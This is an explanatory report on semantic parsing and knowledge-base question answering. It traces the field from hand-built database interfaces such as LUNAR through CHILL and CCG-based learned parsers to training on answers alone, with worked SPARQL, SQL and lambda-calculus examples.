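# Semantic parsing and knowledge-base question answering: why they lost ground, and whether they remain a route to machine language understanding

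## What are semantic parsing and knowledge-base question answering?

Semantic parsing means translating a sentence of ordinary language into a formal expression of its meaning, usually one that a computer can run. Knowledge-base question answering means answering ordinary-language questions from a store of structured facts. The two overlap because one way to answer such a question is to translate it into a database query and run the query. Researchers have worked on systems of this kind since the 1960s. LUNAR, an early one, let users query a database about moon rocks in English. The practical motive has changed little since then. In *A Survey on Semantic Parsing*, Kamath and Das (2018) point out that much of the world's information is in structured databases, and that people should be able to access it without knowing a formal query language.

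### From a sentence to an answer

Percy Liang (2016), in *Learning Executable Semantic Parsers for Natural Language Understanding*, explains the method with the question "What is the largest prime less than 10?" A semantic parser turns this sentence into the expression

max(primes ∩ (−∞, 10))

Here "primes" stands for the set of all prime numbers and (−∞, 10) for the set of all numbers below 10. The symbol ∩ means the overlap of two sets, and "max" picks the largest member. An expression like this, which a machine can evaluate against a body of data, is called a *logical form*. The program that evaluates it is the *executor*, and the result is the *denotation*, which here is 7.

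A semantic parser can also handle questions about non-mathematical data and requests for an action rather than an answer. "What is the tallest mountain in Europe?" becomes a query to a geographical database, with Mount Elbrus as its denotation. "Cancel all my meetings after 4pm tomorrow" becomes a command to a calendar program, and executing it removes the meetings.

Designers of a parser also have to choose a formal language for it to write. First-order logic, the textbook logic of "all" and "some", can express "Every prime greater than two is odd". It has no means of gathering objects into a set and counting them, so "How many primes are less than 10?" is beyond it. Liang handles that question by adding a device from the lambda calculus, a notation for functions:

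count(λx. prime(x) ∧ less(x, 10))

The expression collects every x that is prime and less than 10, then counts the collection. Its denotation is 4. Other parsers output database queries or general-purpose code such as Python.

The field's terminology is loose. Kamath and Das treat "logical form", "meaning representation" and "program" as near-synonyms. The first two are worth distinguishing. A *meaning representation* is any formal encoding of a sentence's meaning, and a *logical form* is one that a machine can execute against data.

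### Facts, tables and queries

A *knowledge base*, or knowledge graph, holds facts as triples, each with a subject, a relation and an object. State Library Victoria (2025) introduces the format with three facts:

| Subject | Relation | Object |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | is capital of | France |
| Paris | has population of | 2,100,000 |
| London | is capital of | United Kingdom |

Paris, London, France and the United Kingdom are *entities*, things with their own entries. An object can also be a plain value, such as the population figure. Since Paris occurs in two triples, the facts form a network that a program can follow from one fact to the next. Large public knowledge bases such as Freebase and Wikidata store millions or even billions of facts in the same way.

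Consider the question "What is the population of the capital of France?" Answering it takes two of the three facts. In SPARQL, the standard query language for knowledge bases, the question becomes:

```
SELECT ?number
WHERE {
  ?city :isCapitalOf :France .
  ?city :hasPopulation ?number .
}
```

A word that begins with a question mark is a variable, a blank for the executor to fill. The lines inside the braces are triples with blanks in them. Only Paris fits the blank in the line about capitals. The line about population uses the same variable, ?city, so Paris has to go there too, and the matching fact supplies 2,100,000 for ?number. The SELECT line marks ?number as the value to return. (The colons abbreviate longer identifiers, which a complete query declares in an extra line at the top.)

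*SPARQL 1.1 Query Language* (2013), the specification from W3C, the web's main standards body, requires a solution to a pattern like this one to fill every variable. If the query named the United Kingdom instead of France, it would return nothing, because the knowledge base lists London as the capital but has no population figure for it.

The same facts fit in an ordinary table named "capitals":

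| city | country | population |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | France | 2,100,000 |
| London | United Kingdom | |

SQL is the standard query language for tables, and in SQL the question is shorter:

```
SELECT population
FROM capitals
WHERE country = 'France';
```

The FROM line picks the table, the WHERE line keeps only the rows for France, and the SELECT line returns one column from those rows. The query is shorter, but it relies on a fixed layout. The table's designer chooses the columns in advance and leaves a gap wherever a figure is missing, whereas a knowledge base can store a new kind of fact as another triple. Semantic parsing with SQL as its output is called *text-to-SQL*. It is often scored by *execution accuracy*, the share of generated queries that return the same result as a reference query.

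Even in this toy case, the parser needs information that the English sentence does not supply. It must match "the capital of" to the relation :isCapitalOf and get the direction right, with the city as subject and the country as object. It must also match the name "France" to the entry :France, which is called *entity linking*. Real knowledge bases make both jobs harder. Lan, He and colleagues (2021), in *Complex Knowledge Base Question Answering*, give the example of the television producer Jeff Probst, whose identifier in Freebase is m.02pbp9. To record that he married Shelley Wright in 1996, Freebase needs an artificial extra entry that connects the two people and the year, because a triple has room for only two of the three. A parser's queries about marriages have to go through that extra entry, even though English questions don't mention it.

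Some systems answer questions from a knowledge base without writing a query. Lan and colleagues divide the field into methods that parse and then execute, as above, and methods that retrieve and then generate. A retrieval system would collect the facts connected to France and rank the candidate answers among them, without producing a logical form. *Foresight-over-Graph* (2026) accordingly defines the task without mentioning queries: given a question, a knowledge base and the entities that the question mentions, predict the set of entities that answers it. Because the answer is a set, a system can get it partly right, so researchers often report *F1*, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of returned answers that are right with the share of right answers that the system returned.

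### Two ideas from formal semantics

The theory behind semantic parsing comes from formal semantics, the study of linguistic meaning with the tools of logic. Its central figure, the logician Richard Montague, held around 1970 that English and the invented languages of logic do not differ in any way that matters to theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Montague Semantics* (2011) points out that he explained this claim in the same sentence: he thought a single mathematically precise theory could cover the syntax and semantics of both. His view allows for other differences, such as the fact that logical languages are designed and English was not.

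Semantic parsing took from this tradition the idea that expressions get their meaning from a *model*, a mathematical structure that assigns each expression an object, a set or a function. For example, the standard model of arithmetic assigns the symbol "primes" the set {2, 3, 5, 7, 11, …}. For the question about France, the knowledge base serves as the model. Montague studied whole classes of models because he wanted to say when one sentence follows from another, which is when it is true in every model in which the other is true. A question-answering system needs just one model, its database. Montague's theory used the translation into logic as a convenience and could in principle skip it, but a question-answering system needs the translation because it produces the formula that the computer runs.

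Because a question's answer depends on a model, one can understand the question without knowing the answer. The SPARQL query above fully expresses the question about France, whether the knowledge base has the right population, an outdated one or none. Liang observes that a person can understand the question about primes without working out that the answer is 7. The parser handles language and the executor handles facts, so engineers can update the census figures in the database without changing the parser. The separation is incomplete, because the parser still needs information about which relations the database contains. It is also disputed whether writing the right query amounts to understanding in any fuller sense.

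The other borrowed idea is *compositionality*, the principle that the structure of a complex expression and the meanings of its parts together fix the meaning of the whole. Writers often credit it to the German logician Gottlob Frege. Nefdt and Potts (2024), in *Compositionality*, find precedents in Frege but trace the modern form to Montague. Liang's example, built up phrase by phrase, illustrates the principle:

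| Phrase | Logical form | Denotation |
|---|---|---|
| prime | primes | {2, 3, 5, 7, 11, …} |
| less than 10 | (−∞, 10) | all numbers below 10 |
| prime less than 10 | primes ∩ (−∞, 10) | {2, 3, 5, 7} |
| largest prime less than 10 | max(primes ∩ (−∞, 10)) | 7 |

One rule combines a noun with a phrase like "less than 10" by taking the overlap of their sets, and another turns "largest" into max. Montague's semantics also treats "walk and sing" as the overlap of the walkers and the singers, which implies that anyone who walks and sings also walks. The way the parts combine matters as much as the parts. Lan and colleagues contrast "the first wife of" a TV producer with "the wife of the first" TV producer. The words are the same, but "first" sorts marriages by date in one phrase and producers in the other, so the two need different queries.

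People can understand sentences they have never met before, and someone who understands "the kitten sleeps" and knows the word "puppy" will understand "the puppy sleeps". The usual argument for compositionality, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004), is that it is part of the best explanation of these abilities. The matching ability in a machine is *compositional generalisation*, which means handling new combinations of words and structures that it has encountered separately. A parser with rules like those in the table has this ability by construction, at least for the words and structures its rules cover.

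Ordinary language follows the principle less closely than arithmetic does. Nefdt and Potts discuss the difficulty of idioms such as "pull strings". A more common difficulty for parser builders is that people leave out information a query needs. Liang cites the remark "I'm in Boston and would like to go to Portland", which a flight-booking system should translate into a request for flights from Boston to Portland. No word in the sentence means "flight", and the system has to treat the speaker's current location as the departure city. Liang concedes that natural language and logical forms differ so much in structure that purely compositional rules are not enough.

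### Meaning without a database

The flight request also leaves out part of what the speaker said, since the booking system has no use for it. Broad-coverage meaning representations take the opposite course and try to encode any sentence at all, with no particular application in view. The best-known is Abstract Meaning Representation, or AMR, which Banarescu, Bonial and colleagues (2013), in *Abstract Meaning Representation for Sembanking*, set out as a graph of who did what to whom. In text form, their graph for "The boy wants to go" is:

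```
(w / want-01
   :arg0 (b / boy)
   :arg1 (g / go-01
            :arg0 b))
```

The letters w, b and g label the graph's three nodes: a wanting, a boy and a going. The label "want-01" refers to a numbered sense of the verb in PropBank, a catalogue of verb senses and their roles. For this verb, arg0 is the one who wants and arg1 is what he wants. The b in the last line refers to the same boy, who is both the one who wants and the one who would go. The full graph is a set of six triples, much like a small knowledge base, but the triples describe a sentence rather than the world.

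AMR can represent sentences with different wording in the same way, so "The man described the mission as a disaster" and "As the man described it, the mission was a disaster" share one graph. It also omits many details, such as tense, articles and the difference between singular and plural, and it has no proper equivalent of the logician's "every". The example graph doesn't show that the wanting is real and the going is only hoped for.

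AMR also represents questions as graphs. In the graph for "What did the girl find?", a node labelled "amr-unknown" stands for the thing she found, but AMR has no executor to fill it in. AMR does not connect "US" with "United States", and Liang notes that a system built on it would still have to work out that "population of X" and "number of people living in X" mean the same thing. In exchange for broad coverage, AMR leaves the link to the data for someone else to build. People also don't always agree on the right graph. When newly trained annotators independently encoded the same 382 sentences from the web, the triples in their graphs matched with an F1 of 0.71.

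### Neural networks and language models

A *neural network* is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It passes an input through a series of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the values it receives and applies a simple non-linear function to those sums. Training adjusts the weights little by little until the network's outputs are close to those in a set of examples.

A *language model* is a program, now almost always a large neural network, that estimates which word or fragment of a word is likely to come next in a text. Its developers train it to imitate huge amounts of writing, and it produces new text one fragment at a time. Nefdt and Potts report that such models seem to learn partial compositional analyses from this training, without anyone giving them rules like those in the table above.

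A language model can answer the question about primes directly, without an inspectable logical form or a separate executor. In 2016, when similar neural networks were new to question answering, Liang noted that they were simpler to build than semantic parsers but needed more data, and that it was unclear whether they could learn complex reasoning that carried over to new cases. After about 2017, semantic parsing lost ground to text search and language models, as it had to forms and menus in the 1980s. The questions for this report are why an approach with such a clear account of meaning declined twice, and whether translation into a formal language, which survives in systems that write database queries, remains a route to machines that understand language reliably.

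## Why did hand-built database interfaces fail to spread?

The first semantic parsers were interfaces to databases, and their designers wrote the grammar and translation rules by hand. According to *Natural language interfaces to databases* (Copestake and Sparck Jones, 1990), researchers chose this task because it seemed restricted enough to be feasible and they expected the experience to carry over to harder kinds of language processing. One of the earliest systems, BASEBALL, dates from 1961. LUNAR, which answered questions about moon rocks in the early 1970s, was the first major landmark and influenced most of the work that followed.

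### How LUNAR turned a question into a program

LUNAR gave geologists access to NASA's chemical analyses of rocks from the Apollo missions. The main table had 13,000 entries and used its own codes, such as AL203 for aluminium and TYPEAS for high-alkali rocks. Woods (1978) explains in *Semantics and Quantification in Natural Language Question Answering* that a geologist should be able to ask about aluminium in high-alkali rocks without knowing either code.

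The system had three parts. A parser used a general grammar of English and a dictionary of about 3,500 words to work out the grammatical structure of the question. A second part used rules to turn that structure into a small program, and a third ran the program on the database.

Each rule in the second component paired a pattern with an action. One pattern required a rock sample as the subject, "have" or "contain" as the verb, and a chemical element, oxide or isotope as the object. Its action was to write (CONTAIN x y), with the sample as x and the substance as y. "S10046 contains silicon", where S10046 is a sample number, became (CONTAIN S10046 SI02). CONTAIN was the name of a procedure that checked the data, and it resembled the English verb only for the programmers' convenience.

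Woods follows a harder question through the system: "What is the average modal plagioclase concentration for lunar samples that contain rubidium?" Plagioclase is a mineral, and in LUNAR its "modal" concentration meant its concentration in the sample as a whole. The parser treated everything after "What is" as one long noun phrase. A rule for "What is …?" questions then specified a command to print whatever that phrase stood for.

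To interpret the phrase, LUNAR worked inwards. The rule for "average" needed a set of measurements, so it called on the rule for "concentration", which looked for a mineral and a sample. It found "plagioclase", which the dictionary translated as PLAG, and "lunar samples". (If the question had not mentioned samples, the rule would have assumed every sample.) The clause "that contain rubidium" matched the same CONTAIN rule as before and narrowed down the samples. With some bookkeeping removed and the variables renamed, the resulting program was:

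```
(FOR THE a / (AVERAGE x /
       (UNION s / SAMPLES : (CONTAIN s RB) ;
           (DATALINE s OVERALL PLAG))) ;
   (PRINTOUT a))
```

The program selects each sample s that contains rubidium (RB) and fetches the table lines that give its overall concentration of plagioclase. It then averages the concentrations from all these lines and prints the result. Woods took the meaning of such an expression to be the procedure the computer carries out.

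LUNAR could also distinguish sentences that differ only in how "every" and "some" interact. "Every sample contains some element" allows a different element for each sample, whereas "There is some element that every sample contains" requires the same element for all of them. LUNAR's notation put "every" and "some" in a different order for each sentence, so the resulting programs checked different things.

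In a demonstration in 1971, a preliminary version of LUNAR answered 78% of the questions correctly. Another 12% failed because of clerical errors, such as mistakes in the dictionary, and 10% because of serious problems in parsing or interpretation. Users had no instructions about phrasing, and their questions went into the system unchanged. However, they could ask only about things the database contained, and they could not use comparatives, which LUNAR could not yet handle. The test therefore left out users who were unsure what the database held, and such users later turned out to be a large part of the problem. Woods acknowledges that LUNAR was never fully tested in operational use.

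### Moving to a new database

The CONTAIN rule worked because someone had marked S10046 as a sample and silicon as an element, and had written a procedure to look up one in the other. Woods had designed the general machinery to be independent of any particular database. He had even tried an earlier version, written for airline schedules, on the system's own grammar, which nobody had designed as data for question answering. But each application still needed its own predicates and classes, with a procedure in the programming language LISP behind each one. Androutsopoulos, Ritchie and Thanisch (1995), in *Natural Language Interfaces to Databases*, conclude that LUNAR and its contemporaries could not easily move to a different database. LADDER, CHAT-80 and TEAM each tried to make that move easier.

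LADDER, from the late 1970s, answered questions about naval command and control. According to SRI International's *A Ladder User’s Guide (Revised)*, it selected the computers to process the queries and connected to them over the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet. *Developing A Natural Language Interface To Complex Data* (Hendrix, Sacerdoti and colleagues, 1978) describes three layers of software between the user and the database programs. This design let LADDER work with different database software, but adapting it to a new subject was harder because it relied on a *semantic grammar*.

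A semantic grammar uses categories taken from the subject matter instead of general ones such as "noun phrase" and "verb phrase". In an example from Androutsopoulos and colleagues, a question about specimens can be "which rock contains" followed by a substance, or "which rock emits" followed by a kind of radiation. This grammar rejects "which rock contains light", which an ordinary grammar would accept, and the category "specimen question" can direct the system to the right tables. But categories for rocks are useless for questions about employees, so each new application of LADDER needed a new grammar. Researchers gradually gave up semantic grammars as they turned to portable systems.

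CHAT-80 kept the general grammar and translated English into logic. "Which birds migrate?" became

answer(X) <= bird(X) & migrates(X)

which means that X is an answer if X is a bird and X migrates. The whole system, including its database of world geography, was written in Prolog, a programming language based on logic, so the computer could run such expressions almost directly. Warren and Pereira (1982), in *An Efficient Easily Adaptable System for Interpreting Natural Language Queries*, report that it answered most questions in well under a second. They wanted as much of the code as possible to be independent of the application, and they limited their ambitions to match. Users would have to learn a restricted subset of English for each application, and the aim was to constrain English until it became "a formal, but user-friendly, query language". That made the system more practical, but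 it weakened the main argument for using English, which was that users would have nothing to learn.

TEAM's designers tried to take linguists out of the process. Martin, Appelt and Pereira (1983), in *Transportability and Generality In A Natural-Language Interface System*, define a transportable system as one that an expert in the subject matter can move to a new application without expertise in AI or linguistics. TEAM interviewed the database administrator about how the database was structured and what language people used to talk about its contents, and added the answers to its dictionary and its model of the subject (Archbold, Grosz and Sagalowicz, 1981, *A Team User's Guide*). To learn the grammar of the verb "cover", it would ask whether "An area is covered" was equivalent to "Something covers an area", which an administrator could answer without any training in grammar. Copestake and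 Sparck Jones point out that the method was hard to extend to verbs with more complicated grammar, such as "require" in "Which courses require students to take Basic Maths?"

A deeper difficulty was that a database's tables don't contain everything a parser needs to interpret questions about them. Copestake and Sparck Jones give the example of asking a university database "Who teaches Smith mathematics?" One table connects lecturers with courses, and another connects courses with students. No table has a relation called "teaches", and none records that the courses named Basic Maths and Algebra are both mathematics, so someone has to supply that information.

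Ambiguity created more work of the same kind. In "List all employees in the company with a driving licence", the employees have the licence. If the request mentions an export licence instead, the company probably has it. The grammar is the same, so someone has to tell the system which things can hold which licences. Pairs of nouns cause similar trouble, since a "city department" could be a department located in a city or one responsible for a city. To handle this, the designers of one system, LDC-1, had the person setting it up list every adjective and noun that could come before each new noun, then define every combination.

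Hendrix and Lewis (1981), in *Transportable Natural-Language Interfaces To Databases*, wrote that preparing an existing system for a new database typically took considerable effort from a specially trained computer professional. According to *Natural-language interface generating system*, a patent for a menu-based alternative, the manual method took a grammar specialist weeks, months or even years, although the inventors had an interest in making that method look slow. Copestake and Sparck Jones thought that porting a flexible interface to a complex database would almost certainly take longer than learning the query language, and would need at least as much skill.

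A database interface that worked well in one place could fail often in another. *Studies in the Evaluation of a Domain-Independent Natural Language Query System* (Jarke, Krause and Vassiliou, 1984) describes a German-language interface that teachers at a school in Mannheim, West Germany, used to analyse the grades of 430 students. One teacher asked 6,603 questions over about a year, and 7% of them failed. The researchers then moved the same version to a technical service department at IBM, where about 53% of questions failed. The user there would not tolerate that error rate, and the researchers dropped their plan to bring in more people.

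The IBM figure comes from only 67 questions by one person in preliminary tests. The school figure makes the system look better than it was, because the developers adapted the application whenever a session revealed a problem, and two other teachers had error rates of 17% and 31%. Still, the gap suggests that success on one database was a poor predictor of success on the next, even for a system designed to be portable.

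### The forecast and the market

In 1985 the research firm Ovum predicted that by 1987 a natural-language interface would be "a standard option" for users of database software. In 1995 Androutsopoulos and colleagues found that people still treated such interfaces as "research or exotic systems". Several were on sale, and some vendors claimed commercial success, but IBM had withdrawn its product LanguageAccess in October 1992.

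Even the products that sold were not clear successes for English-language querying. INTELLECT, the first widely available general-purpose system, was reasonably successful, but it was expensive and needed considerable customisation. Q&A, a cheap program for personal computers, sold well, but Copestake and Sparck Jones attribute this partly to its other features and report that many buyers never took up the English interface.

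Androutsopoulos and colleagues attributed the lack of acceptance mainly to problems inherent in these interfaces and to the success of the alternatives. One frequent complaint was that users could not tell which questions a system would accept. MASQUE, a system based on CHAT-80's code, could answer "What are the capitals of the countries bordering the Baltic and bordering Sweden?" A user who saw this would reasonably expect it to handle "and" in general, but it could not answer the same question without the second "bordering". Users also commonly made the opposite mistake of giving up, after one failure, on other questions that seemed equally difficult but that the system could have answered.

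Users also could not easily tell why a question had failed. If a database had no information about salaries, rewording a question about salaries would not help, but people kept rewording because they thought the system had not understood their English. In other cases the database had the answer and a different wording would have worked, but the user stopped trying. Some systems displayed messages such as "unknown word" or "unknown concept" to distinguish the two cases.

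Forms and menus avoided this confusion. To find Thompson's manager with a form, the user typed "Thompson" in the name box, and the system filled in the department, telephone number and manager. The boxes showed what the user could ask, and any query that fitted them got an answer. English was better for questions such as "Which department has no programmers?" or "Which company supplies every department?", which are awkward to express on a form. But Copestake and Sparck Jones note that many databases were set up for a limited range of queries, for which they thought menus more suitable. They also say that natural-language interfaces were then most successful in adventure games, where working out which commands the program accepts is part of the puzzle.

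### English against SQL

Supporters of natural-language interfaces argued that people would find English easier than a formal query language. Researchers at New York University tested this between 1981 and 1983 with an English version of the system from the Mannheim school. Their database covered more than 40,000 graduates of the university's business school and their donations. For over six months, eight paid participants answered real requests for information from it. Each participant used English in one phase and SQL in the other, and the design assigned each request to two people, one working in each language. Jarke and colleagues report these results:

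| | English | SQL |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved essentially correctly | 17.1% | 44.2% |
| … in the first phase | 4.8% | 39.1% |
| … in the second phase | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Queries submitted per task | 15.6 | 10.0 |
| Words and symbols per query | 10.6 | 34.2 |
| Minutes per task | 120 | 108 |

English queries were much shorter than SQL queries, but people needed more of them, so using English saved no time overall. When the two attempts at each request were compared, SQL did better in 61% of cases and English in 18%.

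The comparison put English at a disadvantage. This was the first application of the English version, and its results improved considerably after the researchers corrected some early errors. The equipment was also poor, with noisy telephone lines and waits that often exceeded 10 to 20 minutes. Participants' mistakes were the main problem in 56% of the failed SQL tasks but only 12% of the failed English tasks, where system limits and technical trouble mattered more. Better engineering could therefore have closed some of the gap.

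In a laboratory test, researchers removed the equipment from the comparison by having 61 business students answer 15 questions with pencil and paper. Students with a few hours' training averaged 71 out of 100 in SQL and 69 in the system's English, which is not a significant difference. A third group, which wrote English queries without any language training, averaged 28. People who already spoke English still had to learn the system's version of it, and they learned SQL about as well in the same time.

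Androutsopoulos and colleagues describe another experiment, in which 55 people used SQL, a graphical interface and an English interface. None of the three was best overall, but English seemed better for queries that combined data from many tables and for queries unlike those in the training. These advantages had to justify the extra cost of an English interface. Most commercial databases already came with a query language, and software could produce forms largely automatically, whereas the English interface needed a long set-up for each database. Few organisations had a reason to pay for an English interface when, on most queries, it performed at best roughly as well as the alternatives.

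### The statistical turn

In 1990, Copestake and Sparck Jones observed that basic research aimed specifically at database interfaces had declined. They thought this was probably appropriate, because building a complete, testable interface was a very large project and many of its requirements were common to other language systems.

In the early 1990s, natural language processing changed its methods. Influenced by successes in speech recognition, researchers stopped writing rules and instead collected examples of the input and output they wanted and fitted statistical models to them. Liang remarks that the problems of language understanding fell out of favour along with the rules. Much of the field turned to narrower tasks, such as sorting documents by topic or labelling each word as a noun or a verb. Even question-answering systems relied on a shallower analysis of the question and a large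 collection of text. The commercial disappointment came before this change, so statistical methods did not cause it, but they drew researchers towards problems that did not require a program to work out what a whole sentence meant. A smaller group kept working on whole-sentence meaning with the new methods, training parsers on sentences paired with their logical forms.

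## How did systems learn to translate questions into queries?

In *Learning to Parse Database Queries Using Inductive Logic Programming*, Zelle and Mooney (1996) used a system called CHILL to build one of the earliest trained parsers for databases. CHILL learned from English questions paired with queries and produced a program that translated new questions.

### CHILL and the GeoQuery questions

CHILL's parsers read a sentence from left to right and keep the pieces built so far on a stack. Each step either moves the next word onto the stack or combines pieces already on it. The hard part is choosing which step to take. In *Comparative Results on Using Inductive Logic Programming for Corpus-based Parser Construction* (1996), Zelle and Mooney illustrate the method with "The man ate the pasta". One possible step marks the second piece from the top of the stack as the doer of the top piece. This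 is right when the stack holds "the man" and "ate", but at first nothing restricts when the step applies, so the parser could also mark "the" as the doer of "man".

CHILL compares the possible steps with the correct analysis. In this sentence it finds one situation where the step is right and four where it is wrong. It then searches for a logical rule that separates the right cases from the wrong ones. The rule might allow the step only when the second piece is a complete noun phrase whose noun belongs to a group that includes "man", "boy" and "girl". CHILL creates this group itself because doing so helps to separate the cases.

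For the database experiment, Zelle and Mooney used about 800 facts on US geography. Students made up questions without having used the database, and an analyst wrote a query for each one in Prolog. One question was about the capital of the most populous state, and the analyst translated it as:

```
answer(C, (capital(S,C), largest(P, (state(S), population(S,P)))))
```

The query finds the state S with the largest population P and returns its capital C. CHILL's query for a new question counted as correct if it returned the same result as the analyst's. With 175 or more training examples, the learned parsers did better than Geobase, a hand-written interface to the same database that came with a commercial Prolog system. The best answered 84% of new questions correctly.

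CHILL still needed a hand-written dictionary that connected words with database terms. Thompson and Mooney removed that step in *Acquiring Word-Meaning Mappings for Natural Language Interfaces* with WOLFIE, a program that builds the dictionary by looking for parts of queries that recur whenever a particular word occurs. CHILL's parsers were almost as accurate with WOLFIE's dictionary as with the 88-entry hand-built one. They also had the first 250 questions translated into Spanish, Japanese and Turkish, and accuracy differed little among the four languages. A hand-built interface would have needed a new grammar for each language.

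The collection eventually grew to 880 questions with their queries, according to UT Austin's *Welcome to Geoquery!*. It became the field's standard test, known as GeoQuery or Geo880.

### From word categories to a query

MacCartney (2014), in *From utterances to logical forms*, dates the "modern era" of semantic parsing to Zettlemoyer and Collins's *Learning to Map Sentences to Logical Form* (2005). Their parser used combinatory categorial grammar, which has only a few general rules and puts most of the grammar into the dictionary. Each dictionary entry gives a word a piece of logical form and a category that determines what the word can combine with.

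The basic categories are S for a sentence, NP for a noun phrase such as "Texas", and N for a noun such as "states". Slashes build the other categories. A word of category A/B forms an A when a B follows it, and a word of category A\B forms an A when a B comes before it. An intransitive verb such as "sings" is therefore S\NP, because it makes a sentence when a noun phrase comes before it. The parser derives "What states border Texas" as follows:

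| Words | Category | Logical form |
|---|---|---|
| what | (S/(S\NP))/N | λf.λg.λx.f(x) ∧ g(x) |
| states | N | λx.state(x) |
| border | (S\NP)/NP | λx.λy.borders(y, x) |
| Texas | NP | texas |
| border Texas | S\NP | λy.borders(y, texas) |
| what states | S/(S\NP) | λg.λx.state(x) ∧ g(x) |
| what states border Texas | S | λx.state(x) ∧ borders(x, texas) |

The first four rows are dictionary entries. Each λ introduces a blank, and combining two phrases fills the first blank of one with the logical form of the other. "Border" takes the noun phrase on its right, so "texas" replaces x, leaving the blank y for whatever borders Texas. "What" takes the noun on its right, so "state" replaces f. The phrase "what states" has the category S/(S\NP), which means that it forms a sentence when followed by a verb phrase without a subject. "Border Texas" is such a phrase, so its logical form replaces g.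 The result describes every x that is a state and borders Texas, and its denotation is Oklahoma, New Mexico, Arkansas and Louisiana.

### Generating and pruning the dictionary

Zettlemoyer and Collins wrote the dictionary entry for "what" by hand, since it would be useful in any subject, and took the one for "Texas" from the database's list of names. The program had to learn the entries for "states" and "border" from training examples that paired whole sentences with whole logical forms, without showing which word went with which part of the formula.

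Their solution, a procedure called GENLEX, was to generate far too many entries and then discard most of them. MacCartney works through the example "Texas borders Kansas", whose logical form is borders(texas, kansas). GENLEX first lists all six unbroken sequences of words, from "Texas" alone to the full sentence. It then applies ten rules to the logical form. One rule turns each constant into a noun phrase, which gives NP : texas and NP : kansas. Another turns a relation between two things into a transitive verb, which gives (S\NP)/NP : λx.λy.borders(y, x). GENLEX then pairs every word sequence with every category. These two rules alone produce 18 candidate entries, of which three are right and the rest are wrong, such as the entry that treats "borders" as a name for Kansas.

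To choose among the candidates, the program needs a way to score derivations. Liang explains the usual method, a *log-linear model*, with the question about the largest prime less than 10. Suppose the grammar contains one rule that translates "largest" as max and a nonsense rule that translates it as min. The question then has two derivations. Each rule has a weight, and a derivation's score is the sum of the weights of the rules it uses, counting a rule twice if the derivation uses it twice. The model converts scores into probabilities with

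p(d) = exp(score(d)) / Σ exp(score(d′))

where d is one derivation and the sum runs over all derivations d′ of the same question. The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes them add up to 1. If the max rule has weight +1, the min rule has weight −1 and all the others have weight 0, the correct derivation gets e/(e + 1/e), or about 0.88, and the wrong one gets 0.12. Training consists of finding weights that make the right derivations probable.

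In Zettlemoyer and Collins's model, each dictionary entry has its own weight. The program parses each training sentence with all the candidates GENLEX produced for it, and keeps only the entries used in the most probable derivation of the annotated logical form. It then adjusts the weights of these entries to make the annotated logical forms more probable, and repeats both steps. An entry that pairs "borders" with Kansas may help with one sentence, but the correct entry helps with many, so its weight grows. On GeoQuery, GENLEX produced an average of 393.8 entries per training example, of which 5.1 remained after pruning. The surviving entries included "run through" for the relation between a river and a state, and "the highest" for the item with the greatest elevation.

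Zettlemoyer and Collins trained the parser on 600 GeoQuery questions and tested it on the other 280. Of the logical forms it produced, 96.25% were entirely correct (the precision). It produced a correct logical form for 79.29% of all the test questions (the recall), and therefore produced none for about 18% of them. An earlier system, COCKTAIL, had a precision of 89.92% and a recall of 79.40%, but its developers had given it an extensive dictionary.

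The low recall came largely from gaps in GENLEX's ten rules. For example, they could not produce an entry that connects "run" with "through" in "Through which states does the Mississippi run?", where the preposition has moved to the front. A user of this parser would often have received no answer, but rarely a wrong one.

### Training on answers alone

Each of those 600 training questions needed a logical form, which only people proficient in a formal language can write. Liang, Jordan and Klein (2011), in *Learning Dependency-Based Compositional Semantics*, argue that so few people can do this that it is hard to collect enough data for an accurate system. Far more people can answer a geography question. In *learning from answers*, also called weak supervision, the training data are therefore questions and answers, and the program has to infer the logical forms.

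The grammar proposes derivations for each question, and the executor runs their logical forms to find out which ones give the right answer. Training then maximises the total probability of those derivations. If xᵢ is the i-th question, yᵢ its answer and θ the list of weights, the objective is

O(θ) = Σᵢ log ( Σ p(d | xᵢ, θ) )

where the inner sum includes every derivation d of xᵢ that executes to yᵢ. The logarithm is 0 when all the probability is on derivations with the right answer, and it falls towards minus infinity as their share approaches zero.

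Liang gives a small numerical case. A question has four derivations with probabilities 0.2, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.3, and only the middle two give the right answer. Their total is 0.5, so this question contributes log 0.5, or about −0.69, to the objective. To improve it, the program computes a target. It sets the probabilities of the failed derivations to zero and divides the others by 0.5 so that they add up to 1:

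| Derivation | Right answer? | Current probability | Target | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | 0.2 | 0 | −0.2 |
| 2 | yes | 0.4 | 0.8 | +0.4 |
| 3 | yes | 0.1 | 0.2 | +0.1 |
| 4 | no | 0.3 | 0 | −0.3 |

The program multiplies each derivation's rule counts by that derivation's difference, sums the results and adds a small multiple of the total to the weights. This raises the weights of rules that occur mainly in successful derivations and lowers the weights of rules that occur mainly in failed ones.

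The target keeps the four-to-one ratio between derivations 2 and 3 because the answer doesn't show which of them expresses the question. Training therefore raises derivation 2 more, only because the model already gives it a higher probability. If derivation 3 is the correct reading and derivation 2 reaches the right answer by luck, training on this question makes the model worse, and only other questions can correct it.

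Liang and colleagues tested the method on GeoQuery. They could not use GENLEX, which needs annotated logical forms, so they used a very loose grammar in which almost any common noun could at first mean "city", "state" or "river". The system correctly answered 87.9% of the test questions, and 91.4% when the researchers also supplied hand-picked words for the database's main terms. The best earlier system, which had learned from annotated logical forms, answered 88.9% correctly.

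The result shows that answers can contain enough information to train an accurate parser, at least with a little help on vocabulary. The researchers got the answers by running GeoQuery's existing queries, so the experiment itself saved no labour. Other researchers later saved labour by crowdsourcing questions and answers, and Liang reports that the field's datasets grew about tenfold as a result.

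### A larger search and lucky answers

Training on cheaper labels made the computation harder. The number of possible derivations grows exponentially with the length of the question, and the program can check an answer only after it has built a complete logical form. Liang and colleagues limited the work with *beam search*, keeping only the 100 highest-scoring partial derivations for each stretch of the question.

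Beam search depends on good weights, but the program needs successful derivations to learn good weights. At the start all the weights were zero, so the search had no guidance. The program found the right answer for only about 30% of the training questions and skipped the rest. Training on the questions it had answered improved the weights, which improved the search, and after a few rounds about 97% of the questions were usable. This process is not guaranteed to succeed, because the objective has many local peaks, and a grammar with thousands of relations instead of a few dozen could leave the program with hardly any questions to start from.

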